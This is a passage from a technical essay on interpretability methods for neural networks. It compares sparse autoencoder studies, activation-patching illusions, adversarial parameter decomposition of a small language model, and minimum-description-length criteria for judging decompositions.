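The middle-sized SAE had separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which included some of the "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. The largest SAE had both the broad atom and the narrow ones.

The limit on active atoms had also risen, from 32 in the two smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave smaller SAEs the higher limit, the dip disappeared. The return of the "a" atom is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size. It suggests that splitting can happen because the code has too few active atoms to represent both the broad feature and the narrow one.

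### How far the results conflict

Studies of dictionary size agree more in their results than in their conclusions. In Leask and colleagues' second-smallest SAE, all 879 atoms that weren't novel had a close match in the smallest one. Peng and colleagues likewise found that most of a small dictionary's atoms persist in larger ones. But we can infer little from this about the rest of a large dictionary. Even if all 4,096 atoms of a small SAE had counterparts in one with 131,072, they would make up only 3% of it. Paulo and Belrose's 30% is a share of all the atoms in a large dictionary, and most of those atoms may represent rarer features.

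Studies disagree about which atoms are mixtures. Leask and colleagues break the atoms of a large SAE into directions like those of a small one, whereas Peng and colleagues break the atoms of a small SAE into those of a large one. Two sets of atoms can each be approximately broken down into the other. If colours and shapes have perpendicular directions, "blue square" is exactly the sum of "blue" and "square". But adding "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" gives a direction that has a cosine of 0.87 with "blue" and accounts for 75% of the squared length of "blue". So a meta-SAE that explains 55% of the variation doesn't show which set of atoms is more basic.

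Sparsity may explain part of this conflict. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had about 35 to 44 active atoms on average at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised the limit on active atoms as their dictionaries grew. If the atomic theory is right, a large SAE with so few active atoms should contain mixtures, as Leask and colleagues found. But in three of the other studies, raising the limit made SAEs with different seeds agree less. Perhaps those limits were already above the right $K$, or training has more trouble finding the best dictionary when more atoms are active. Nobody knows whether a language model has a right $K$, or what it would be.

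The seed studies partly support the prediction that common atoms are the most stable. But in Lim and colleagues' experiments, how often an atom was active predicted its stability only slightly better than guessing. Closeness to other atoms in the same dictionary predicted it much better, with close neighbours making an atom more likely to be stable. Peng and colleagues interpret clusters of similar atoms as a sign of mixtures that share an ingredient. If that applies here, some of the most stable atoms are mixtures, and agreement between seeds can't be used to identify the atoms that aren't.

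The studies also used different kinds of vectors. The seed studies and Leask and colleagues used language model activations that later layers process. Peng and colleagues used embeddings, which are a model's final output. Their results are good evidence that SAEs can find stable structure in such outputs, but they can't show whether a network computes with "a" and "ab" as separate parts, because no later layer processes the embeddings.

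## Which ablations a decomposition must survive

Chughtai and Bushnaq object that a sparse dictionary may describe the data passing through a layer but miss what the layer does with them. Agreement between training runs can't rule this out. Researchers can learn what a layer does by removing or changing parts of it and observing the effects. This suggests a counterfactual criterion: a decomposition should account for what the network does on ordinary inputs and what it would do without some of its parts. Whether a decomposition meets this criterion depends heavily on which changes we test. If we test too few, a table of memorised answers can pass, and if we allow any change, some reasonable decompositions fail.

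### Clear labels from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters whose weights were wholly or partly random. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average size and spread as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest. They also used the models before training. As a control, they gave a trained model a fresh random vector every time a token appeared, so that even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

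A language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen atoms from each SAE, basing each description on texts that activated the atom. The language model was then given texts with some tokens marked and had to judge from the description whether the marks showed where the atom was active. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models.

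A random layer can pass on whatever sparse structure the text already has, and an SAE can find it there. Suppose the activations entering a layer are sums of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ holds their strengths. Multiplying $x$ by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same strengths along new directions. Heap and colleagues' toy experiments suggest that random layers with a nonlinear step may even make activations sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

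The atoms did differ in how many different tokens they responded to. In random networks, a typical atom responded to one token or a handful at every depth, whereas atoms in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. Heap and colleagues don't deny that SAEs pick up things a network learned in training. But a clear label is weak evidence that an atom captures something learned, since atoms from random networks can have equally clear labels.

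### A patch through an unused path

Changing a direction and watching the output seems like a better test, but it can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three neurons. The network turns a number $x$ into the activation $h = (x, 0, x)$ and then computes

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third seems to carry the signal.

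Suppose we run the network on 1 and replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from a run on 5. If we copy the third neuron, the activation becomes (1,0,5) and the output is 5, as expected. If we instead copy the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, an equal mixture of the first two neurons, the activation becomes (3,2,1) and the output is again 5. Copying along this direction transfers variation in the first neuron to the second, which is normally inactive. Parasite features arise in a similar way, when a mapping links a direction the model doesn't use to one it does.

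Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the task with two names. They looked for the signal that records which name came first, in a layer of 3,072 neurons. The layer's output matrix has only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the layer's activation space have no effect on anything later. Patching a single direction found by distributed alignment search removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. When they dropped the part of that direction that has no effect on the matrix's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire layer increased the preference by 8%. The same correction made much less difference to a direction in the main stream of activations between layers, where patching removed 140.7% of the preference before the correction and 127.5% after it.

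Makelov et al. (2023) call the 46.7% an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term and argue that the correction would also rule out good directions. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron's direction (0,0,1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the way.

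That calculation doesn't quite work, because patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1 and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Once we rescale it, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes. The suspicious mixture also passes, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer, (0, 2, 1), and both candidates reduce to it. So the correction can't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the coordinates puts the mixture in the third neuron's role. They reply that in GPT-2 a similar rotation would have to mix the layer's neurons with activations from other parts of the model.

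Wu and colleagues suggest seeing the small network as computing $x - x + x$, which copies its input in two different ways. We can check this by patching three perpendicular directions one at a time, again from 5 into 1:

| Part copied | Change in output |
|---|---|
| $(0,0,1)$ | +4 |
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | +4 |
| $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ | −4 |
| Whole activation | +4 |

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that this kind of sum holds in general for small changes. If we split a state into perpendicular parts and patch each one separately, the changes in the output add up to the change from patching everything at once. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. If the sum roughly holds for GPT-2's layer, everything outside the patched direction must contribute about −55%.

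Tanyel and Ayvaz also trace most of these excesses to how researchers train the direction. Training that rewards ever larger effects selects directions whose effects the rest of the state cancels. In one small model that read movie reviews, patching a trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models.

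Wu and colleagues seem right that the direction's effect is a fact about GPT-2's weights. They also point out that the direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they would call a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several parts often contribute to one signal, so a part can matter without changing the answer on its own. But the direction's effect doesn't show that this layer supplies the signal, because copying the whole layer doesn't supply it. The two effects cancel, so removing only one is disruptive while removing both is harmless, and a decomposition needs a rule for such cases.

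### Dividing the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, count both members of a cancelling pair as important. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, divides a network's weights instead of its activations. It builds on two earlier methods that researchers had applied mainly to toy models. Attribution-based parameter decomposition introduced the idea of splitting the weights into parts that add up to the original, with only a few parts used on any given input. Stochastic parameter decomposition did this with less compute and tested the parts by removing random amounts of them.

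The new method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each piece $U_cV_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix that measures how much of the direction $V_c$ is in the incoming activation and writes that amount along the direction $U_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent features in superposition. Adding the remainder $\Delta$ to the sum of the pieces gives exactly the original matrix.

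A second network, trained alongside the pieces, reads the model's activations and gives every piece a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. An importance of 0 is a claim that we could remove any amount of the piece there without changing the model's output. An importance of 1 means that the piece has to stay. To test these claims, the researchers multiply each piece by a mask

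$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1,$$

and run the model with the weights $\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^\top$, plus a masked share of $\Delta$, which always has importance 0. If $g_c = 1$, the mask is 1 whatever the value of $r_c$. If $g_c = 0$, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and if $g_c = 0.3$, it can be anything from 0.3 to 1. Ideally, the output should stay nearly the same for every possible choice of the numbers $r_c$.

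Nobody can try every choice, so training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

- the change in the output under masks that a search has chosen to do as much damage as possible;
- the change in the output under random masks;
- the total importance of the pieces, so that few are necessary on any one input;
- an extra charge for pieces that are important very often, which encourages a piece with two unrelated jobs to split in two;
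- the size of the leftover $\Delta$.

The adversarial search is the main addition to the earlier methods. Random masks tend to average out, so they can miss a rare but damaging combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the search, they could then find masks that made the model do worse than random guessing.

### The lookup table

A weaker test would remove all the unimportant components together and check that the output stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a worthless decomposition that passes this test. It has one component for each training input, a set of weights made up to give the right output on that input and labeled important only there. Another component, labeled unimportant everywhere, equals the original weights minus all the made-up ones. The components add up to the network's weights, only one is needed for each input, and the output is right on every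 training input. The decomposition is just a table of answers that we could construct without looking inside the network.

Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, so it doubles its input, and there are three training inputs. The table has a component of 2 for each input and a last component of −4, which add up to 2. On any training input, the one important component gives the correct answer by itself. If we also leave on a component that belongs to another input, the weight becomes 4 and the network gives twice the correct answer. If we leave on the last component instead, the weight becomes −2. The table therefore passes when we remove all the unimportant components or none of them, but fails when we remove only some, so we have to test those combinations too.

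The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Without this property, explanations of many single inputs might never combine into an explanation of the network.

We can apply the same reasoning to coloured shapes. Imagine a layer that passes on two colours and two shapes, each along its own direction, to later layers that use them separately. Could we divide its weights into one piece for each combination, the way an SAE might divide its activations? As vectors,

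$$(\text{blue}+\text{square}) + (\text{red}+\text{circle}) = (\text{blue}+\text{circle}) + (\text{red}+\text{square}).$$

A piece measures its input along a fixed direction, so its responses to a blue square and a red circle must have the same total as its responses to a blue circle and a red square. A piece that responded with strength 1 to blue squares and 0 to the other three would give totals of 1 and 0, which is impossible. Any "blue square" piece must therefore also respond to some other combination, and leaving it on for that combination disturbs what the layer passes on. Separate pieces for blue, red, square and circle avoid this problem. On a blue square, the "red" and "circle" pieces produce nothing, so we can remove them or leave them on.

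Sparsity training tends to get this answer wrong, but the answer depends on the data. If every square is blue and every circle is red, two combined pieces also pass the test, and each input needs only one piece instead of two. The test varies the weights, not the inputs, so it can't show how the layer would treat a blue circle.

The size of the network that assigns importances is another reason to worry about lookup tables. From the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model they decomposed. A network that large could perform much of the computation itself by choosing suitable pieces for each input, just as a flexible enough mapping can supply an algorithm that a model lacks. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily get almost perfect reconstruction from the important pieces alone if they trained for it, and they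 don't treat such a score as good evidence. The masks protect against this problem because the importance network can't control which unimportant pieces stay on.

### Pieces of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 pieces for its 24 weight matrices, not counting the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. By the end of training, 9,972 pieces were still alive, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. At a typical position in a text, 205 of these, about 2%, had some importance.

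A single piece can span several of the model's built-in parts. Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads, which direct attention separately, and researchers have usually studied them one by one. In this model, several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found one piece, spread over those heads, whose removal sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing other pieces of the same matrix had little effect.

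They also repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count includes only pieces active at least once in a million tokens, so it is lower than 9,972.) For transcoders, the number of atoms in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary, the pattern behind feature splitting. The flat count is good evidence that the method doesn't keep producing narrower pieces whenever more are available, but it doesn't show that the four runs found the same pieces.

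How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on the masks. The table gives the model's average prediction error on new text, and the share of its original training after which it was equally good:

| Pieces kept | Prediction error | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
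| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance used as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the pieces reproduce the model almost perfectly. But the model predicts worse when we keep only the pieces with some importance than when we apply random masks, which leave the others partly on, so those other pieces must together do something useful. The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes most of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training.

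### Transcoders under changed conditions

Bushnaq and colleagues found that their method raised prediction error less than transcoders trained in the usual way, for the same number of active parts. This was true whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per layer or the parameters in those parts. The comparison is a little unfair to the transcoders, because they are usually trained to match the activations at each layer, while the parts in the new method only have to preserve the model's final output.

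They therefore trained transcoders on the final output as well. With every layer replaced, a transcoder can read either the original model's activations or the activations that the earlier replacements have altered. These are the rises in prediction error:

| | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
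| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders outperform the pieces when trained under the same conditions they are tested on, but they fail badly under the other conditions. A transcoder trained only on altered activations learns to correct the errors of the transcoders before it, which the original layer does not do. This is a clear case of what Olah calls mechanistic unfaithfulness, and testing only under the training conditions would not have revealed it.

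The pieces probably survive ablation better because a masked model keeps the original's nonlinear steps and a subset of its weights. Training on many different masks must help too. The pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoders on a test of how coherent their activating texts are, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Given Heap and colleagues' results, that score is much weaker evidence that the pieces belong to the model than their behaviour under changed conditions.

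### How much robustness to demand

The decomposition does not survive a determined search. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the worst masks they could find moved the model's predictions from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
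| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 11 nats. So by 160 steps, removing supposedly unimportant pieces makes the model assign high probability to the wrong tokens.

Requiring a decomposition to survive every possible ablation would be too strict, however. In superposition, idle circuits still add a little interference. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each randomly add 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity. Their total is typically about 0.3 in either direction, which may be harmless. But if an adversary removes only the negative contributions, the total is about 5. The idle circuits would then all count as important, and we would have to reject a decomposition that describes the network well.

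Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this problem in their evaluation by making the search use the same masks for every text in a batch. Interference differs from text to text, so masks that exploit it on one text should have little effect on others, while a systematic fault in the decomposition will affect many texts. The figures in the table already include this restriction, and a single choice of masks can still ruin the predictions across 128 texts. Random interference is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and some of the pieces are probably wrong or have the wrong importances. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that a better search during training would make the decomposition substantially more robust.

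They have no general answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which removals researchers will actually want to make. Someone who wants a model to forget biology would remove the pieces that matter only for texts about biology, and hope that the model behaves as before on everything else. That person is unlikely to hit by chance on a combination of removals that takes hundreds of steps of deliberate search to find. This seems sensible for removals that people choose by hand. It is less reassuring if an automated process chooses them to improve some score, because that process is also a search and might find the same weak points as the adversary.

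### One decomposition or many

Decompositions that started from different random weights agree only moderately. For each piece in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar piece in another and averaged the cosines. The average was 0.52 for the directions that pieces read and 0.48 for the directions they write. For whole pieces, which have to match in both, it was 0.28. This is far above the 0.01 for untrained pieces, but much too low to show that the runs found the same parts. Transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.35 to 0.44, slightly below the separate directions. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored much higher, at 0.61 for those spanning several layers and 0.81 for those replacing one.

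Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable. If two pieces are always important together, the masks never separate them, and any other two pieces with the same sum pass the same tests. If this explains the disagreement, grouping pieces that occur together into larger components should reduce it. But the average for grouped components was only 0.32, hardly more than for single pieces. The grouping may have failed because the researchers didn't tune the method carefully, or training may stop at different imperfect solutions.

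Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is one correct decomposition. They think a network could quite possibly have many equally good ones, all faithful to its mechanism, and they would give up some agreement between runs for more faithfulness. The transcoder results support their position to some extent, because the transcoders that agree best across runs still replace each layer with a different kind of function.

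The ablation requirement alone doesn't determine a single decomposition. The undivided network passes every test because its one component is always important, which leaves nothing to remove. The requirement does exclude divisions that are too fine, such as the lookup table, whose parts work alone but interfere with each other. The only reason to divide the network at all comes from the other terms in the training loss, which penalize the number of important components and how often each is needed.

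## The shortest description as a criterion

The penalties in parameter decomposition favour accounts that need few pieces on each input, which take less space to write down. The minimum description length principle generalises this preference. We should prefer the account that takes the fewest bits to state among those that reproduce the same data.

### A code in two parts

The simplest version is a two-part code, which first states a model and then states whatever else we need to recover the data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, write the total length for outputs $y$, given inputs $x$, as

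$$L = \min_\theta \big\{ L(\theta) - \log_2 Q_\theta(y \mid x) \big\}.$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to state the model $\theta$, and $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the actual data. An outcome with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to record, so the data take few bits when the model predicts them well. A more complicated model shortens the total description only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the description of the model.

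Dennett (1991) made a related point with pictures in *Real Patterns*, reprinted in an anthology edited by Bedau and Humphreys. In his example, a program prints 900 dots in alternating runs of ten black and ten white, then adds noise. We can record the picture dot by dot in 900 bits, or state the pattern in a sentence and list the exceptions. The exceptions take about 73 bits if the noise flips 1% of the dots, about 422 at 10%, and all 900 at 50%, when the pattern saves nothing.

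For Dennett, a pattern is real if it gives a description of the data shorter than a list of every dot. Several patterns in the same data can pass this test, such as "blue square", "blue" and "square", so the test is weaker than a rule that selects the shortest description. According to McAllister, Dennett also wanted real patterns to be projectable, meaning they extend to new cases. Martínez and a co-author derive a simpler criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another.

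But being short isn't enough to make a description an explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. They count a compression as an explanation only if it aids understanding.

### Writing down Putnam's mapping

The principle directly answers Putnam's rock example. For an ordinary chip, the mapping from physical states to computational ones can be a short rule such as "a voltage above 1 counts as 1", and the rule stays the same length however long the chip runs. For the rock, we can either list its states one by one, in which case the list grows with every step, or work out the automaton's state from the time, in which case the mapping has to contain the automaton's rules. Either way, whoever writes the mapping has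 done the whole computation without any help from the rock.

*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) makes this criterion precise. An interpretation consists of two functions, one mapping states of the physical system to states of an abstract machine, and the other mapping the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. Whatever the machine would do under other conditions must have a counterpart in the system. Millhouse ranks rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program that computes the two functions.

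He also judges this length relative to the complexity of the machine. Chalmers's example of a device that always outputs zero shows why this matters. If we put a prime test into the mapping, we could interpret the device as testing for primes. A prime test takes only a few lines of code, so the mapping is short in absolute terms. But it is about as long as a description of the prime-testing machine, so the device contributes nothing.

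Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Aaronson (2011) makes a similar argument about running time in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. To use a waterfall to help choose chess moves, we would need a procedure for translating chess positions into waterfalls and back, and that procedure would almost certainly solve the chess problem by itself.

David Joslin objected that ordinary computers use features such as virtual memory, in which the operating system keeps moving a program's data around. The mapping from the hardware to the program then looks complicated, although the computer is plainly running the program. In *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity. This seems right, because the computer stores a table of where everything is, and the mapping can refer to that table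 instead of listing every move.

Millhouse treats implementation as a matter of degree, so he doesn't need a cut-off between genuine and contrived mappings. But his criterion does little to settle whether the AND/OR gate computes AND or OR, since "high means true" and "low means true" are equally short. The same problem arises with Shagrir's three-level device, where the two mappings differ only in whether the threshold is 2.5 or 5 volts.

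For neural networks, a two-part code gives a rule for how much accuracy must improve to justify a more complex mapping. The earlier debate over flexible mappings lacked such a rule. Suppose that two extra layers raise a mapping's accuracy on yes-or-no answers from 90% to 98%. Recording which predictions were wrong then takes 0.14 bits per answer instead of 0.47. If the extra layers have 100,000 parameters of 8 bits each, they shorten the total description after about 2.4 million answers. The rule would still not exclude parasite features.

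### Bits for a dictionary

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the principle to SAEs. They imagine transmitting a network's activations to a friend by sending the dictionary once and then the code for each activation.

Consider two dictionaries that reconstruct the same activations equally well. One has 1,000 atoms, of which 10 are active at a time. The other has 100,000 atoms, of which 5 are active. The number of bits needed to name the active atoms is

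$$\log_2\binom{1000}{10} \approx 77.8, \qquad \log_2\binom{100{,}000}{5} \approx 76.1.$$

The second code has half as many active atoms, but naming them takes almost as many bits because there are so many more to choose from.

The strengths separate the two codes. At 7 bits each, they add 70 bits to the first code and 35 to the second, for totals of about 148 and 111. But we also have to send the dictionaries. If each atom has 768 entries of 8 bits, the small dictionary takes about 6 million bits and the large one about 614 million. The cost per input depends on how many inputs share this expense:

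| Inputs described | 1,000 atoms, 10 active | 100,000 atoms, 5 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 154 bits | 726 bits |
| 10 million | 148 bits | 173 bits |
| 100 million | 148 bits | 117 bits |

The large dictionary becomes the better choice at about 17 million inputs. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on between 5 million and 500 million activations, so the better choice could change within a single study.

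Precision can also change which dictionary gives the shorter description. With 10 million inputs and 15 bits per strength instead of 7, the totals are 228 bits for the small dictionary and 213 for the large one.

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the bits needed to state the dictionary, because they become negligible per input as the data grow. That is true for a fixed dictionary, but more data also justify a bigger one. An atom with 768 entries of 8 bits takes 6,144 bits to state. If it saves 20 bits whenever it is active, it shortens the total description after about 300 uses, and with enough data even a very rare atom will reach that number. The principle therefore doesn't determine a dictionary size until we say how much data we want to describe. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for each atom in use to the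 training objective, alongside penalties for the strengths and the reconstruction error.

Ayonrinde and colleagues give $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ bits as an upper bound on a code's description length, where $L_0$ is the number of active atoms, $D$ is the total number of atoms, and $B$ is the number of bits per strength. A public SAE for GPT-2 has 65 active atoms out of 25,000, which gives 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per strength. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens would take about 2,006 bits (the paper prints 13,993 because it multiplies two terms that its formula adds). The comparison overstates the SAE's advantage, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the alternatives are lossless.

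They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The shortest description came from an SAE whose atoms looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had atoms that resembled whole digits, and denser ones had atoms for small fragments. Strokes seem like the natural parts of a digit, but these SAEs described the images themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether the shortest description finds the parts that a network uses.

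### "Blue square" again

Sparsity favours a "blue square" atom whenever blue and square occur together, but description length sometimes doesn't. Ayonrinde and colleagues show this with a model of two properties, each present or absent, that can be described with either of two dictionaries. One has an atom for each property. The other has three atoms, for "blue only", "square only" and "blue square", and at most one is active at a time.

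Suppose each property is present on half the inputs. If the properties are independent, recording whether each atom is active takes 2 bits per input with the two-atom dictionary and 2.43 with the three-atom one, so the two-atom dictionary gives the shorter description. If the properties occur together on 45% of inputs, the three-atom dictionary gives the shorter description, because it takes 1.57 bits while the two-atom one still takes 2.

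This result depends on coding each atom separately. The two codes contain the same information, because we can translate either into the other. A code that used the relations between atoms would take the same number of bits for both dictionaries, 2 in the independent case and 1.47 in the correlated one. The dictionaries would then differ only in the bits needed to describe the third atom, which are few because it is the sum of the other two.

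Ayonrinde and colleagues code atoms separately because they require "independent additivity", which means that we can understand each atom by itself and add up the explanations. Without this, researchers would have to learn what every combination of atoms means, and there are far too many combinations. So the preference for separate atoms comes from a requirement about human understanding as well as from compression.

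Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) later questioned whether an atom should be a single direction. In *Structuring Sparsity*, they group directions into blocks, each of which can represent a feature that varies in several ways. Their total description length is the sum of the bits for the active blocks, the code inside them, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Naming blocks takes fewer bits than naming individual atoms. Choosing 10 atoms out of 1,000 takes 78 bits, but if the atoms are grouped into 500 pairs, choosing 5 pairs takes only 38.

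Fel and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, an image network. They first degraded its activations to see how much error various tasks tolerated, and found a limit of about 20% for classifying images but only about 10% for estimating depth. At both error levels, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, usually with two to four directions per block. Even when a block could use 16 dimensions, it used about three on average.

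Different SAEs can choose different axes within the same plane. Using blocks could remove this difference, because a block represents the whole plane. In another image network, SAEs had separate atoms for curves at different angles, whereas one block covered every angle. Fel and colleagues call the separate atoms an artifact of the SAE. A shorter description of the activations supports this, but we would still have to check whether later layers use the angle as one variable.

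Minimizing code length can also favour atoms that mix features. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study SAEs on simplified data with known concepts. They prove that if the best SAE with a given limit on active atoms mixes concepts, then any SAE with one concept per atom needs more active atoms to reconstruct the data equally well. They count active atoms instead of bits and leave out the dictionary's description length, so their theorem doesn't apply directly to a full two-part code. But Ayonrinde and colleagues' model also favours combined atoms when features are strongly correlated, even though the network may use those features separately.

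### The choice of language

Any description length depends on the language of the description. The formula $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ lists active atoms in order, although the order doesn't matter. If we use it for the earlier example, naming the atoms takes 100 bits for the small dictionary and 83 for the large one, instead of 78 and 76. This choice of encoding has nothing to do with the network, yet it widens the gap from under 2 bits to almost 17. Bennett (2024) argues more generally in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that simplicity is a property of a model's form, while generalisation depends on what the model does, so any connection between them depends on how we interpret the form.

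The standard reply is that the choice of language changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, because a program of fixed length can translate between any two general-purpose programming languages. This is a good reply to Putnam, whose list of states grows without limit while the translation program stays the same size.

This defence works less well for dictionaries. The constant applies to the shortest possible programs, but researchers use particular formulas, and the differences between those formulas recur on every input. If researchers used the shortest programs, exact codes that are easy to translate into each other would be almost equally long, as with "blue square". The theorem makes the comparison less arbitrary, but it also removes most of the difference we wanted to measure. Independent additivity seems a better defence, because it justifies a particular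 language by how researchers will use the atoms.

The choice of precision is easier to deal with. Ayonrinde and colleagues set a limit on the error and reduce the precision of the strengths until they reach it. Yang and colleagues use a prequential code, which doesn't require sending the model. The sender and receiver train the same model on the data sent so far, use it to encode and decode the next batch, then retrain. We could do the same with dictionaries, although the description length would then depend on how well the training method works.

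### Near ties

Many rival descriptions have almost the same length. Suppose 20% of inputs concern animals and a quarter of those concern birds. A dictionary can have separate atoms for "bird" and "other animal", or an "animal" atom and a "bird" atom that can be active only when the "animal" atom is. According to Ayonrinde and colleagues, the second option is always shorter, but here it is only slightly shorter, at 0.884 bits per input instead of 0.896. Choosing the sparsest circuits in small XOR networks also left ties.

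In the animal example, the difference of 0.012 bits per input adds up to about 12,000 bits over a million inputs, which is far from a tie. But the effects of arbitrary features of the code add up in the same way, and the choice between listing atoms in order and naming them as a set changes the totals by much more than 0.012 bits per input. It is probably best to compare lengths under several reasonable codes and treat the accounts as tied if their ranking changes.

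### What should the description describe?

Even with a perfect code, we have to decide what to compress. An SAE gives a short description of activations, while parameter decomposition is meant to give a short description of the weights that matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that researchers ultimately want a short description of the forward pass, the steps that turn an input into an output, and that neither of these is one. They call the description length of the parameters "merely a proxy measure" for that of the forward pass and say they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

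These lengths can differ. In Chughtai and Bushnaq's $x^2$ example, a full description of the activations has to cover all ten neurons, but the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the difference as two compression problems. A layer has to keep the information that the network's task requires, whereas an SAE has to preserve the activation itself. A small piece of a weight matrix might also be harder to understand than its size suggests if it serves two unrelated purposes.

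Bushnaq and colleagues' extra penalty on pieces that matter often partly accounts for this, and they also justify it in terms of precision. Suppose a small error $\delta$ in a piece's numbers changes the output by an amount proportional to $\delta^n$ on every input where the piece matters. If the piece matters on $s$ inputs, the total change is proportional to $s\delta^n$. Keeping that total fixed as $s$ grows takes about $\frac{1}{n}\log_2 s$ extra bits per number. With $n=2$, a piece that matters on a million inputs needs about 5 more bits per number than one that matters on a thousand.

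Their method for grouping pieces into larger components has to balance two kinds of length. Each time a group matters, the description costs

$$\log_2 k + \alpha r$$

bits, where $k$ is the number of groups and $r$ is the group's rank, which is roughly the number of pieces in it. The first term is for a reader who already has the full list of groups and only needs to know which one to look up. The second is for a reader who sees one input in isolation and needs the pieces themselves. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much the second reader counts.

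The answer depends heavily on $\alpha$. With 1,024 groups, naming one takes 10 bits. If two single pieces matter equally often, merging them shortens the description when they occur together in more than about 17% of each piece's uses for $\alpha = 1$, or 67% for $\alpha = 10$. With $\alpha = 0$, the shortest description puts the whole network into one group, because naming the only item on a list takes no bits.

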